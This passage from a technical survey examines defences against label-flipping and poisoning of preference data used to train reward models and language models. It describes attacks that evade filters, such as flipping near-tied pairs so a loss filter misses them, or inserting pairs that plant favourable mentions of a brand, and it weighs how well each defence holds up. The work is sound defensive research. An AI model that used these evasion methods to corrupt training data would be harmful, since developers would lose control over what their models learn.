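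The rules did worse on text, even when they used the true centres. On IMDB film reviews, an adversary who added points equal to 3% of the data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. Each review had 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to the label, and Steinhardt and colleagues think this made the added points harder to detect.

In practice a defender has to estimate the centres from the corrupted data. With estimated centres, adding 30% more points raised the error from about 1% to 40% on the digits and from about 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The attack put nearly all its points in one spot, which shifted the class centre and rotated the slab until that spot fell inside it. Adding up to 5% more points had little effect on the error for either data set.

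These numbers don't translate directly to label flips. The closest experiment used a simple attack that inserted copies of clean examples with the opposite label, keeping only copies that would pass the filter. It did much less damage than the main attack. But it was meant to raise the overall error, and the copies weren't chosen to push the model in a particular direction.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later found, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, that a range of filters fail against an adversary who anticipates them. Label flips pose a simpler problem, because a flipped example has an ordinary input. Paudice and colleagues had already noted that outlier detection can weaken attacks that create new points but is of limited help against flips.

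### Filters applied to difference vectors

Many outlier detectors ignore the label and look only for strange inputs, such as garbled text or unusual embeddings. Flipping a preference label leaves both responses unchanged, so these detectors give the pair the same score before and after the flip and cannot detect it.

If the preferred response is stored first, the input depends on the label, because flipping the label turns the difference vector $d$ into $-d$. A filter can use this only if its score differs between $d$ and $-d$. The length of the vector is the same for both, so it cannot reveal a flip. Spectral filters are nearly as insensitive to flips. They subtract the mean from each difference vector and score the example by its squared projection onto the direction in which the data vary most. Squaring removes the sign, so the label affects the score only through the mean, which is often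 small compared with the spread.

**Class-centre rules.** Write $v = y\,d$ for a signed difference vector. Because the order of the responses is arbitrary, the two classes are mirror images. If the centre of one is $m$, the centre of the other is $-m$, where $m$ is the mean signed difference vector, the signed sum divided by the number of pairs. The squared distance in the sphere rule becomes

$$\lVert v - m \rVert^2 = \lVert d \rVert^2 - 2\,v\cdot m + \lVert m \rVert^2,$$

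and the slab rule limits $2\lvert (v-m)\cdot m \rvert$. In both, the label of a pair matters only through $v \cdot m$.

In the earlier example, 10,000 pairs have difference vectors of length 1 and a signed sum of length 2,000, so $m$ has length 0.2. A pair with an average value of $v \cdot m$ is 0.98 from the centre, and flipping its label moves it to 1.06. Real difference vectors vary in length, and that variation could easily hide such a small change.

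The flips also move the centre. Random flips mostly shorten $m$, so the order of the pairs along it stays roughly the same. But the 1,000 targeted flips that cancel the signed sum also reduce $m$ to zero. Every pair is then at distance 1, and the sphere and slab rules can no longer separate correct labels from flipped ones. A few more flips reverse $m$, and the correct labels begin to look suspicious.

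The first gradient step from the reference policy moves the weights in the direction of $m$. After that step, the pairs with the most negative $v \cdot m$ have the highest loss, so on preference pairs one side of the slab acts as a loss filter for a model that has trained for a single step. The other side removes the pairs that agree most strongly with the average, which is hard to justify when the worry is flipped labels.

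Loss filters remove the pairs with the highest loss, which are those where the fitted model most confidently predicts the opposite label. A flipped label on a clear-cut pair will usually be among them, but an honest minority preference on the same pair has exactly the same loss.

Suppose a share $p$ of people would prefer the first of two responses and random flips strike at rate $e$. Among the recorded labels that favour the second response, the proportion that are flips is

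$$\frac{e\,p}{e\,p + (1-e)(1-p)}.$$

With a flip rate of 5%, this gives:

| Share who prefer the first response | Labels favouring the second | Proportion of those that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32.0% | 11% |
| 83% | 20.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 14.0% | 32% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 84% |

Spam filtering is like the bottom row, where most of the dissenting labels deleted are errors. The expert judgements that Lv and colleagues collected on research reports are closer to the second row, where about four in five deletions would remove an honest opinion.

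These deletions also distort the reward scale unevenly. For example, clean data might contain 1,000 similar pairs whose labels split 90 to 10 and another 1,000 whose labels split 60 to 40. A well-fitted model would give the minority labels a loss of 2.30 in the first group and 0.92 in the second. A filter that removes the 5% of labels with the highest loss would delete 100 labels, all from the first group. The first group's remaining labels would then be unanimous, which would inflate its estimated reward difference, while the second group would not change.

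The filter can also remove correct labels from hard pairs. A long, polished answer may contain one wrong number, and a careful labeller will choose the plainer answer that gets it right. If the fixed features mostly describe length and style, the model will confidently predict the wrong choice, and the filter will delete a label that shows what the features miss.

Targeted flips can make a loss filter remove correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. In the spam example, 200 of the 300 pharmacy adverts are labelled "not spam". A model that recognises these adverts as a group will give each a 67% chance of being legitimate. The flipped labels then have a loss of 0.41 and the correct ones a loss of 1.10, so the filter deletes the correctly labelled adverts first. The same can happen with preference data when flipped labels outnumber correct ones among similar pairs.

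**Confident learning** uses cross-validation to stop a model from memorising the label it is checking. A linear model with 384 weights trained on 160,000 pairs can't memorise much anyway, so on fixed features confident learning should behave much like an ordinary loss filter. It also doesn't help against the pharmacy spammer, because a random split leaves about two flipped labels for every correct one in each part of the data.

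Confident learning also mistakes honest disagreement for error. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair and the model predicts this correctly, the model gives the recorded label an average probability of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. By symmetry, this is the threshold for both classes. The model gives the majority choice 80%, which is above the threshold, so confident learning marks all the dissenting labels, a fifth of the data, as errors.

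**Influence filters** have an advantage if the defender has a trusted set on which to measure held-out loss. When targeted flips have pushed the weights away from where the trusted pairs would put them, $G$ is large and the pairs with the worst scores are the ones pushing the weights in the harmful direction. When the weights already fit the trusted pairs, $G$ is close to zero and the scores give little reason to delete pairs that express minority opinions. But the trusted pairs have to cover the kind of comparison that the adversary attacked. If the defender takes the held-out pairs from the corrupted data, the weights already fit them, so $G$ is close to zero even though the model is wrong.

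### Tests on preference data

The published experiments mostly use loss filters and outlier detection. The nearest one to the fixed-feature case is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their adversary flips labels to make a reward model rank one chosen item above as many others as possible (promotion) or below them (demotion). They tested three kinds of removal:

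- a spectral filter, applied to the two feature vectors of each pair joined end to end with the preferred one first;
- a loss filter that trains once, deletes 1.5 times as many pairs as the adversary flipped, and trains again;
- Meta-Sift, a newer method for finding suspicious data.

They also tried ALIBI, which keeps all the examples. It adds random noise to the labels during training and then corrects for that noise.

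One of their data sets came from Amazon product reviews. They turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and represented each review by fixed features from BERT, a pretrained language encoder. The adversary had to flip 10% of the labels for complete success against a linear reward model on these features, compared with 5% for a three-layer network. Neither the spectral filter nor the loss filter helped much. When 10% of the labels were flipped, ALIBI reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion.

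The loss filter failed even though Wu and colleagues gave it the exact number of flips and, at the 10% budget, let it delete 15% of the data. This is fairly strong evidence against loss filters for a linear reward model, though it comes from one data set and one family of attacks.

Wu and colleagues also collected comparisons of short clips from simulated robots and Atari games. In most of the robot tests, the spectral and loss filters had no significant effect, while ALIBI clearly helped in two of the three environments. On the Atari games, the loss filter usually did about as well as ALIBI, but neither helped much, especially once the adversary had flipped 10% of the labels.

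The defences did worst on a language model. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model on about 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and flipped 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90 pairs. The attack succeeded almost every time, with or without a defence. They ran the experiment only once and left out Meta-Sift because it needs repeated training. Many responses in this data set appear in several comparisons, so flipping a few of the comparisons that involve one response can change its score completely.

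At that budget the loss filter deletes about 135 pairs. Reward models trained on this kind of data put the wrong response first in perhaps 30% of test pairs, so thousands of honestly labelled pairs may also have high loss. The filter would remove the flipped pairs only if their losses were higher than those of nearly all these honest pairs.

An adversary can also choose flips that are hard to detect. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack for lengthening responses that Kusaka and colleagues later modified to need fewer flips. The attack starts with pairs in which the labeller preferred the shorter response and keeps those to which a clean reward model gives nearly equal scores. It then flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the data set. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69 whichever response is labelled as preferred, so a loss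 filter doesn't detect the flip.

Wang and colleagues applied the attack to the full PKU-SafeRLHF data set of about 330,000 pairs and trained a LLaMA model with reinforcement learning. As a defence, they deleted the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss and trained again.

| | Clean labels | 5% flipped | 5% flipped, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
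| Responses longer than the clean model's | n/a | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Harmful responses | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

The filter undid about 39% of the added length, but the share of harmful responses rose by another two percentage points. A likely reason is that many of the deleted pairs were correctly labelled safety examples on which the reward model did badly. Wang and colleagues did not run the filter on clean labels, which would have tested this directly. The reward model's accuracy on safety recovered, but they found more generally that higher accuracy did not reliably give a safer language model. Some of the two-point rise could therefore be chance variation in the reinforcement learning.

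Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, filtered ordinary data without deliberately flipped labels. They trained small Llama reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, deleted between 2% and 10% of the pairs and trained again. They compared three filters. The first used the margin between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which ranks pairs in the same order as the loss. The second deleted pairs at random. The third used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. GPT-4o helped pick out 32 safety-related features, and the filter deleted the pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe by those features.

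The model with one billion parameters had a safety score of 92.3 on the RewardBench test before any deletion. Deleting 4% of the pairs with the safety-feature filter raised the score to 94.2, but at 10% the gain shrank to about one point. With the margin filter, the model scored between 92.2 and 93.0, hardly better than the 91.2 to 93.0 it scored with random deletion. Results were similar for a model with three billion parameters. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at higher deletion rates to the loss of rare, informative pairs, although they did not check which pairs those were.

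Their experiments show that the damage from flipped labels depends heavily on which labels are flipped. The smaller model's safety score was 92.8 after 5% of the labels were flipped at random, but 71.8 after they flipped the 5% that most strongly favoured safe responses. In the second case, the score for ordinary chat stayed above 91. They did not try the filter on the flipped data. It might do well, since it uses the same features they used to choose the flips, but a real defender would have to guess which property the adversary was attacking.

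In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that add preference pairs instead of flipping existing ones. They tried to make a language model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They used another model to write responses that did this, then added pairs containing these responses to two data sets: 3,500 to SHP (1% of the data) and 2,000 to part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and data set. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary HH-RLHF pairs averaged 71.8% both before and after the attack, so checking accuracy would not have revealed it.

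Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that detection is ineffective against this attack without running a detector. They compared each new response with the clean response it was modelled on and found the two very similar in wording and meaning. A defender would not have the clean response for comparison, but could look for the chosen name, which appears in every added pair. Counting unusual names might well have exposed the attack on HH-RLHF, but it would not help against flips, which add no text.

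They had more success with keeping the data for the two training stages separate. Normally, they used the same corrupted data set for supervised fine-tuning and for training the reward model. To test separation, they took 32 responses per prompt from the poisoned language model and had a reward model trained on clean data pick the best. The reward model rarely picked a response containing the planted name until later rounds of training, when most of the 32 responses contained it. They did not go on to train a language model on these choices, so the benefit over a whole training run is an extrapolation. It is consistent with the finding by Sanderson and colleagues that corrupting both stages worked when corrupting either one alone did not. DPO offers less protection of this kind, because it trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model to check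 its responses.

Wu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one person labels. About 70 people labelled the full PKU-SafeRLHF data set, so four dishonest ones could have corrupted nearly 6% of it. None of the filters in these experiments used the labeller's identity. A filter that used it could judge each labeller on thousands of choices, which is much easier than judging a single pair. It would still have to distinguish dishonest labellers from honest ones with unusual tastes.

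## Relabelling from nearest neighbours

Changing a flipped label back undoes all of its effect on the signed sum, while deleting it undoes only half. But relabelling a correct pair does twice the harm of deleting it, so a defender who relabels needs good evidence of the correct label. Paudice and colleagues took that evidence from the most similar examples in the training set.

### The algorithm and its main test

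Their algorithm has two settings, a number of neighbours $k$ and a threshold $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1. For each training example, it finds the $k$ other examples whose inputs are closest in Euclidean distance. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label is at least $\eta$, the example gets that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

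Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attacker to flip the labels of examples far from the decision boundary, where a wrong label does most damage to a linear classifier. Most neighbours of such an example have the correct label and outvote the wrong one. Close to the boundary, the vote will also change some correct labels, but they expected these mistakes to do little harm because they would affect both classes about equally.

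Their main test uses $\eta = 0.5$. With two classes, the more common label among the neighbours always has a share of at least one half, so the condition for relabelling always holds. An example does not count as its own neighbour, so its current label has no influence. The algorithm therefore replaces every training label, suspicious or not, with the majority label of its neighbours, and the linear classifier learns to imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier.

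The test used three data sets, each split at random ten times into 100 training examples, 100 validation examples and a test set. At each step, the greedy attack tried flipping each remaining label, retrained the classifier each time and kept the flip that most increased the loss on held-out data. The defender chose $k$ by accuracy on validation examples that the attacker could not alter.

| Data set | Features | Error after 20% flips, relative to clean | With relabelling |
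|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 30 | 2.8 times | About the clean level |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 6.0 times | Very slightly above it |
| Spambase | 54 | 4.5 times | About the clean level |

Relabelling nearly cancelled the effect of an attack designed to do as much damage as possible, but it slightly raised the error when no labels had been flipped. In further tests on BreastCancer, large values of $k$ worked better when many labels had been flipped, and small values when few had. Raising the threshold weakened the defence.

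The test favoured the defender in two ways. First, the trusted validation set was as large as the training set, so the defender could have trained on its 100 correct labels instead. Paudice and colleagues did not report that comparison. Second, the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm but did not account for the defence. Paudice and colleagues left to future work attackers who try to avoid detection or who coordinate their label flips towards one goal.

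### Scattered and concentrated errors

When flips are random, the success of a majority vote is easy to calculate. If each neighbour independently has the right label with probability $q$, and $k$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$Q_k(q) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{k-j}.$$

This is the two-class case of a formula that *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) derives for any number of classes. With a flip rate of 20% and 11 neighbours that all have the same correct label, $Q_{11}(0.8)$ is 98.8%, so relabelling would reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 1.2%.

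Real neighbours do not always share a correct label, and a more general result comes from Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error any classifier could achieve, $n$ the number of training examples and $D$ the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The constant $L$ limits how fast the probability of a label can change with distance. For random flips at rate $e$ below 50% and $k \ge 8$, the expected error of the nearest-neighbour classifier on clean data is at most

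$$R^* + \frac{2R^*}{\sqrt k} + \frac{2e}{(1-2e)\sqrt k} + 5\max(L,\sqrt L)\,\sqrt D\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/(1+D)}.$$

The flip rate appears only in the third term, which shrinks as $k$ grows. At a flip rate of 20%, this term is 0.20 for 11 neighbours and 0.07 for 100. If $k$ grows with the data but more slowly than $n$, the error approaches $R^*$, just as it would without flips. With a single neighbour, however, the error equals the flip rate even with unlimited data and perfectly separable classes.

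The last term measures how far away the neighbours are, and with many features it hardly shrinks as the data grows. For 160,000 examples, 384 features and 11 neighbours, the factor $(k/n)^{1/(1+D)}$ is 0.975, and halving it would take about $2^{385}$ times as much data. The bound is therefore not useful in practice for typical text embeddings, although nearest neighbours may do much better than the bound if the embeddings mostly vary along a few directions.

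Gao and colleagues also show that the majority label can be wrong when the two labels have different flip rates. Suppose 30% of negative labels and 10% of positive ones are flipped. An example whose true chance of being positive is $p$ then appears positive with probability $0.6p + 0.3$, so the majority is wrong wherever $p$ lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Using more neighbours does not help in that range. The problem mostly disappears for preference pairs stored in arbitrary order, because +1 and −1 then have no fixed meaning and random flips affect both at the same rate.

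Errors that share a neighbourhood are much harder to correct. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. Most of a poodle's nearest neighbours then have the wrong label too, so a majority vote keeps the error. They tested this on MNIST by grouping the images of each digit into clusters and giving all the images in one cluster the same wrong label. A neural network trained with 20% scattered errors still reached nearly 100% accuracy, but with 20% concentrated errors it reached about 80%. They argue that a nearest-neighbour classifier fails for the same reason, and that its accuracy is roughly the share of test examples that lie outside the corrupted regions.

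### Learned and pretrained features

Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to tell which images are alike, so later methods measure distance between features from a neural network. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, trained a preliminary network on the corrupted data, compared examples by its final-layer outputs and deleted those whose labels disagreed with their neighbours' labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this generally beat the alternatives when the label errors were random, but it did worse when the errors followed a fixed mapping from one class to another.

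Their theorem allows any pattern of corruption, but the permitted range of $k$ depends on the smallest distance between two corrupted examples. If two of them coincide, the theorem gives no guarantee. When it does apply, the neighbours agree with a label if and only if it is the more probable label for that input, except where the two labels are almost equally probable. Applied to preference data, a filter with this property would delete every honest minority preference outside those near-ties.

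Kong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, corrected labels instead of deleting them. They trained a network, relabelled each example using its 100 nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, restarted the network from scratch and repeated this ten times. One version used all examples as possible neighbours. The other used only those with low training loss, starting with 20% of each class and adding more in each round. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, ordinary training reached 83.0% accuracy, the first version 89.4% and the second 92.0%. With 80% errors, the figures were 21.3%, 56.8% and 59.7%.

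The gains at an 80% flip rate depend on having ten classes, because the correct label still has a 20% share while each wrong one has only about 9%. With two classes, the same rate would make the wrong label the majority almost everywhere. Kong and colleagues also found that small values of $k$ did badly when all examples could serve as neighbours. Features from the last convolutional layer worked better than those from earlier layers or from the fully connected layer after it.

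SimiFeat, introduced in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021), finds neighbours using fixed features from a network trained on other data, so the corrupted labels cannot affect the distances. One version flags each label that differs from the neighbours' majority. The other ranks labels by their agreement with the neighbours and flags the lowest, using an estimate of how many labels are wrong to decide how many to flag. Both assume that an example and its neighbours very probably share a true class and have the same flip rates.

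A recent evaluation suggests that SimiFeat is least reliable when errors are rare. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking version on CIFAR-10 with five feature extractors and error rates from 1% to 40%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels flagged, reached 0.91 at 40% random errors. At low error rates the method performed poorly because it overestimated the number of errors and flagged many correct labels. When all the mislabelled images in a class got the same wrong label, performance also fell at high error rates, because identical errors ended up in the same neighbourhood. A targeted attack on preference data may pose both problems, since it can succeed by corrupting under 1% of the labels and may concentrate the errors on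 similar pairs.

### Measuring distance between preference pairs

There seems to be no published test of neighbour relabelling on preference labels, so whether it would work on them is a matter of argument. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) and *PLC-DPO* (2026) both review methods for noisy preferences that change the loss, reweight or filter pairs, or correct labels using a language model's own probabilities. None of these methods compares a pair with its neighbours. The closest method is *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a similarity-based method for simulated control tasks that its developers tested with mistaken labels.

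The algorithm needs one change before it can run sensibly. Because a pair and its swapped copy are the same piece of data, the distance should ignore the sign of the difference vector:

$$\delta(i,j) = \min\big(\lVert d_i - d_j \rVert,\ \lVert d_i + d_j \rVert\big).$$

If the second length is the smaller one, pair $j$ matches pair $i$ only after a swap, and its label must change sign before it counts. With $s_{ij} = +1$ when $d_i \cdot d_j$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, the new label is

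$$y_i' = \operatorname{sign} \sum_{j \in N(i)} s_{ij}\, y_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest pairs by $\delta$.

The pair from the earlier example has $d$ = (0.5, −0.6) and label +1. Another pair is stored as (−0.45, 0.62) with label −1. Both labellers preferred the more accurate and shorter response. The ordinary distance between the vectors is 1.55 and the labels appear to disagree, but with the sign adjustment the distance is 0.05 and the labels agree.

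Without the adjustment, the result depends on the order in which the file stores the two responses in each pair. If the order is random, the algorithm misses about half of the useful neighbours. If the preferred response always comes first, every label is +1, so every example has the same label as its neighbours and the algorithm changes no labels, however many an adversary has flipped.

The sign is unreliable for short difference vectors, because $d_j$ and $-d_j$ are then almost equally close to $d_i$. Short vectors have little effect on the signed sum, so a wrong sign matters less for them, and for a zero vector it doesn't matter at all.

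A more serious problem is that close neighbours may not share a preference. Under a linear reward, two pairs with nearly the same difference vector have nearly the same preference probability. But real labellers may want a long answer to a legal question and a short one to a request for the time, and the difference vector may not record which question was asked. The embedding can also cause this problem. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes cases in which a standard embedding places a text closer to one that expresses the opposite opinion in similar words than to one that expresses the same opinion in different words. Its examples are statements of opinion rather than pairs of responses, but a frozen text encoder could cause the same problem with response pairs.

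### A majority vote exaggerates preferences

Even with ideal neighbours, a majority vote removes honest disagreement along with flipped labels. The following illustration assumes that nobody has flipped any labels and that all of a pair's neighbours have the same preference probability.

Suppose 70% of honest annotators prefer the first response. Each neighbour's label favours it with probability 0.7, so the majority of 11 neighbours favours it with probability $Q_{11}(0.7)$, about 92%. After relabelling, about 92% of such pairs have the label +1. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model turns these shares into reward differences through the log-odds:

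$$\log\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85, \qquad \log\frac{0.92}{0.08} \approx 2.5.$$

The estimated reward difference is almost three times too large. The same calculation for other splits gives:

| Honest share for the first response | Share after relabelling | True log-odds | Log-odds after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.4% | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 92.2% | 0.85 | 2.47 |
| 80% | 98.8% | 1.39 | 4.44 |
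| 90% | 99.97% | 2.20 | 8.13 |

The distortion is uneven, so dividing all rewards by a constant would not correct it. Using more neighbours (a larger $k$) makes it worse, because a majority vote among more neighbours comes closer to unanimity. This conflicts with the theory for random flips, where a larger $k$ helps.

*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) supports the illustration with a theoretical analysis of data in which several people label each example. A logistic model fitted to all the individual labels recovers the true probabilities, but one fitted to majority votes roughly learns the probability that the majority is right.

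Random flips would do less harm here than the defence. At a flip rate of 10%, the 70% share falls to 66% and the log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.66. Relabelling the corrupted data from 11 neighbours raises the log-odds to 1.88, much further from the true value of 0.85. In reinforcement learning, tripling all the reward differences has the same effect as dividing the penalty $\beta$ by three, so the language model would move further from its starting version than its developers intended.

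A higher threshold reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If at least nine of the 11 neighbours must agree, the algorithm leaves most labels in the 70% group alone, and the share rises only to 79%, which gives log-odds of 1.35. Paudice and colleagues found that a higher threshold also leaves more flips uncorrected.

A defender could instead replace each label with the average of its neighbours' labels, which would preserve a 70–30 split. For a linear reward model, however, this would achieve very little. The new signed sum is

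$$\sum_i d_i\,\frac1k\sum_{j\in N(i)} s_{ij}\,y_j = \sum_j y_j\left(\frac1k \sum_{i:\,j\in N(i)} s_{ij}\,d_i\right).$$

If neighbours have nearly the same difference vector up to sign, and each pair is a neighbour of about $k$ others, the bracket is close to $d_j$. Averaging then barely changes the signed sum or the fitted weights, so any damage from flipped labels remains. With close neighbours and fixed features, the benefit of relabelling comes almost entirely from rounding the average to +1 or −1, which also removes honest disagreement.

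Rounding can still be useful if the defender only needs to know which response is better. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) prove that when the assumed model is even slightly wrong, training on individual labels can lead to the wrong classifier however much data there is. Training on aggregated labels can still lead to the right one, and their framework covers votes among nearest neighbours. The Bradley-Terry model with a few hundred fixed features is surely somewhat wrong, so this result supports relabelling. But it concerns only which response wins, not by how much. For one problem of ranking several items from comparisons, their own solution keeps the vote frequencies instead of rounding them.

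### When the flips share a neighbourhood

Suppose 300 pairs have nearly the same difference vector $d$, and each pair's neighbours are a random sample of the others. The table gives the group's total contribution to the signed sum, in multiples of $d$, before and after relabelling from 11 neighbours.

| Honest labels | Majority labels flipped | Without a defence | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
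| 300 to 0 | 60 | +180 | +293 |
| 300 to 0 | 200 | −100 | −227 |
| 210 to 90 | 0 | +120 | +253 |
| 210 to 90 | 90 | −60 | −152 |

When neighbouring pairs should all have the same label and only a minority are flipped, relabelling corrects nearly all of the flips. Once the wrong labels are the majority, the vote flips correct labels instead, and more than doubles how strongly the labels push training in the wrong direction. A second round would probably flip most of the remaining correct labels.

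Honest disagreement makes it easier for the adversary to reverse a local majority. If everyone agrees on the 300 pairs, reversing the majority takes 151 flips. With a 70–30 split it takes 61, and with a 60–40 split only 31. When the pairs are nearly tied, like those in the attack for lengthening responses, the adversary needs hardly any flips.

Targeted flips do not have to be neighbours. The flipped pairs must all push the signed sum in the same direction, but with 384 features they can do so and still differ greatly from one another. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the target direction and they are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two is only about 0.09. Most of a flipped pair's neighbours could then have clean labels, and relabelling might correct the flip.

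Attacks that promote or demote a single response are more likely to produce clusters. The flipped pairs all contain that response, so their difference vectors share one of their two feature vectors. If the feature vectors are otherwise unrelated and equally long, two such difference vectors have a cosine of about 0.5 after the sign adjustment, compared with about zero for pairs that share no response. The nearest neighbours of a flipped comparison are then likely to be other comparisons that include that response, many of which the adversary has also flipped.

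## Correcting preference labels with model votes and trusted data

Most relabelling methods for preference data check each label against a model's prediction, whereas neighbour voting checks it against the labels of similar pairs. A model combines evidence from the whole data set, so it can be used to detect a wrong label even when the pair has no close neighbours. In most of these methods, however, the model was trained on the same labels it is used to check.

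### Votes among reward models

In the second *Secrets of RLHF* paper, from January 2024, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the models on average favoured the response the labeller had rejected.

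Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by preference strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. On validation pairs, models trained on the weakest 20% of the data did worse than random guessing. Those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time, and those trained on the stronger groups did much better. Flipping the labels in the weakest 20% and retraining improved accuracy, which they took as a sign that many of those labels were wrong.

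Correct labels could produce the same pattern. Take a linear reward model with weights $\theta$, and let $B$ be the set of pairs with negative preference strength, so that $y_i\,\theta \cdot d_i < 0$ for each of them. Adding these up gives

$$\theta \cdot \sum_{i \in B} y_i d_i < 0.$$

The signed sum of the selected pairs points away from $\theta$, so a model trained on them alone first learns the opposite of what it would learn from the full data set. This happens even if every label in $B$ is an honest minority preference.

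Comparing the human labels with GPT-4's gives better evidence of errors. On validation pairs, the two matched for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Flipping the labels of the lowest 500 would make most of them match GPT-4's, but GPT-4's labels would probably also differ from those of honest annotators with minority views. Wang and colleagues also used the corrected reward models for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 rated the resulting language models clearly safer on hostile prompts, with a smaller gain in helpfulness.

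Voting among models does not help when the reward model is linear on fixed features. With a penalty on the weights, its loss has a single minimum, so ten training runs in different orders all end at the same weights. Ranking pairs by preference strength is therefore the same as ranking them by training loss, and the method becomes a loss filter that reverses labels instead of deleting them.

Flipping labels also exaggerates preferences. If a defender flips every label with a negative preference strength, $\theta$ predicts all the new labels correctly. Scaling $\theta$ up then always lowers the loss on the pairs, and only the penalty keeps the reward differences finite. Wang and colleagues also tried softening the doubtful labels so that, for example, a recorded preference counts as 90% for one response and 10% for the other. This limits how confident the model can become.

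### Estimating the probability that a label is correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each label is to be correct and train on both directions of the pair in proportion. Let $p_i$ be the current model's probability for the recorded preference, and let $\eta$ be the reliability of the annotator, meaning the share of that annotator's labels that are correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that label $i$ is correct is

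$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta}{p_i\,\eta + (1-p_i)(1-\eta)}.$$

The pair's loss becomes $-w_i \log p_i - (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)$. After each model update, the annotator's reliability moves towards the average $w_i$ of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

With $\eta$ = 0.9, a label to which the model assigns 50% probability has $w$ = 0.9. At 10% probability, $w$ is 0.5 and the two directions balance. At 2%, $w$ falls to 0.16, so the pair mostly trains the model in the opposite direction. On fixed features, the method multiplies each pair's contribution to the signed sum by $2w_i - 1$, which is 1 when the label is fully kept and −1 when it is fully reversed. When this factor is zero, the pair still pulls the model towards indifference between the two responses, so the effect is not the same as deleting the pair.

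Cao and colleagues mainly tested RE-PO on data built from UltraFeedback prompts, without adding flipped labels. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B, and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9, but only about 31% with starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55.

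They also used MultiPref, a data set with 227 identified annotators, where RE-PO improved on DPO by 3.0 points for Mistral-7B and 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. In a separate experiment, they added noise at several rates to the labels of one or two simulated annotators, and the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

*PLC-DPO* (August 2026) adds a third possibility: that neither response is clearly better. It starts from the margin $z_i$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation to get $s_i$. It then gives each pair three weights that add up to 1:

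$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_c\, e^{s_i/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_f\, e^{-s_i/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_t\, e^{-|s_i|/\tau'}.$$

The constants $\pi_c$, $\pi_f$ and $\pi_t$ set the initial expectations, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how quickly the weights respond to the margin. The first weight applies to the ordinary DPO loss, the second to the loss with the label reversed, and the third to a loss that pushes the margin towards zero. Training uses plain DPO for the first 7% of the run, then mixes in the correction, most strongly for pairs where one weight is much larger than the others. Because the method subtracts the average margin, it can treat a pair as probably flipped even when the raw margin slightly favours the label.

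The main comparison covered 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO's responses beat DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. RE-PO's rate was 49.2%, no better than DPO. Cao and colleagues used different training settings and a different judge, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that RE-PO's gains depend on the set-up.

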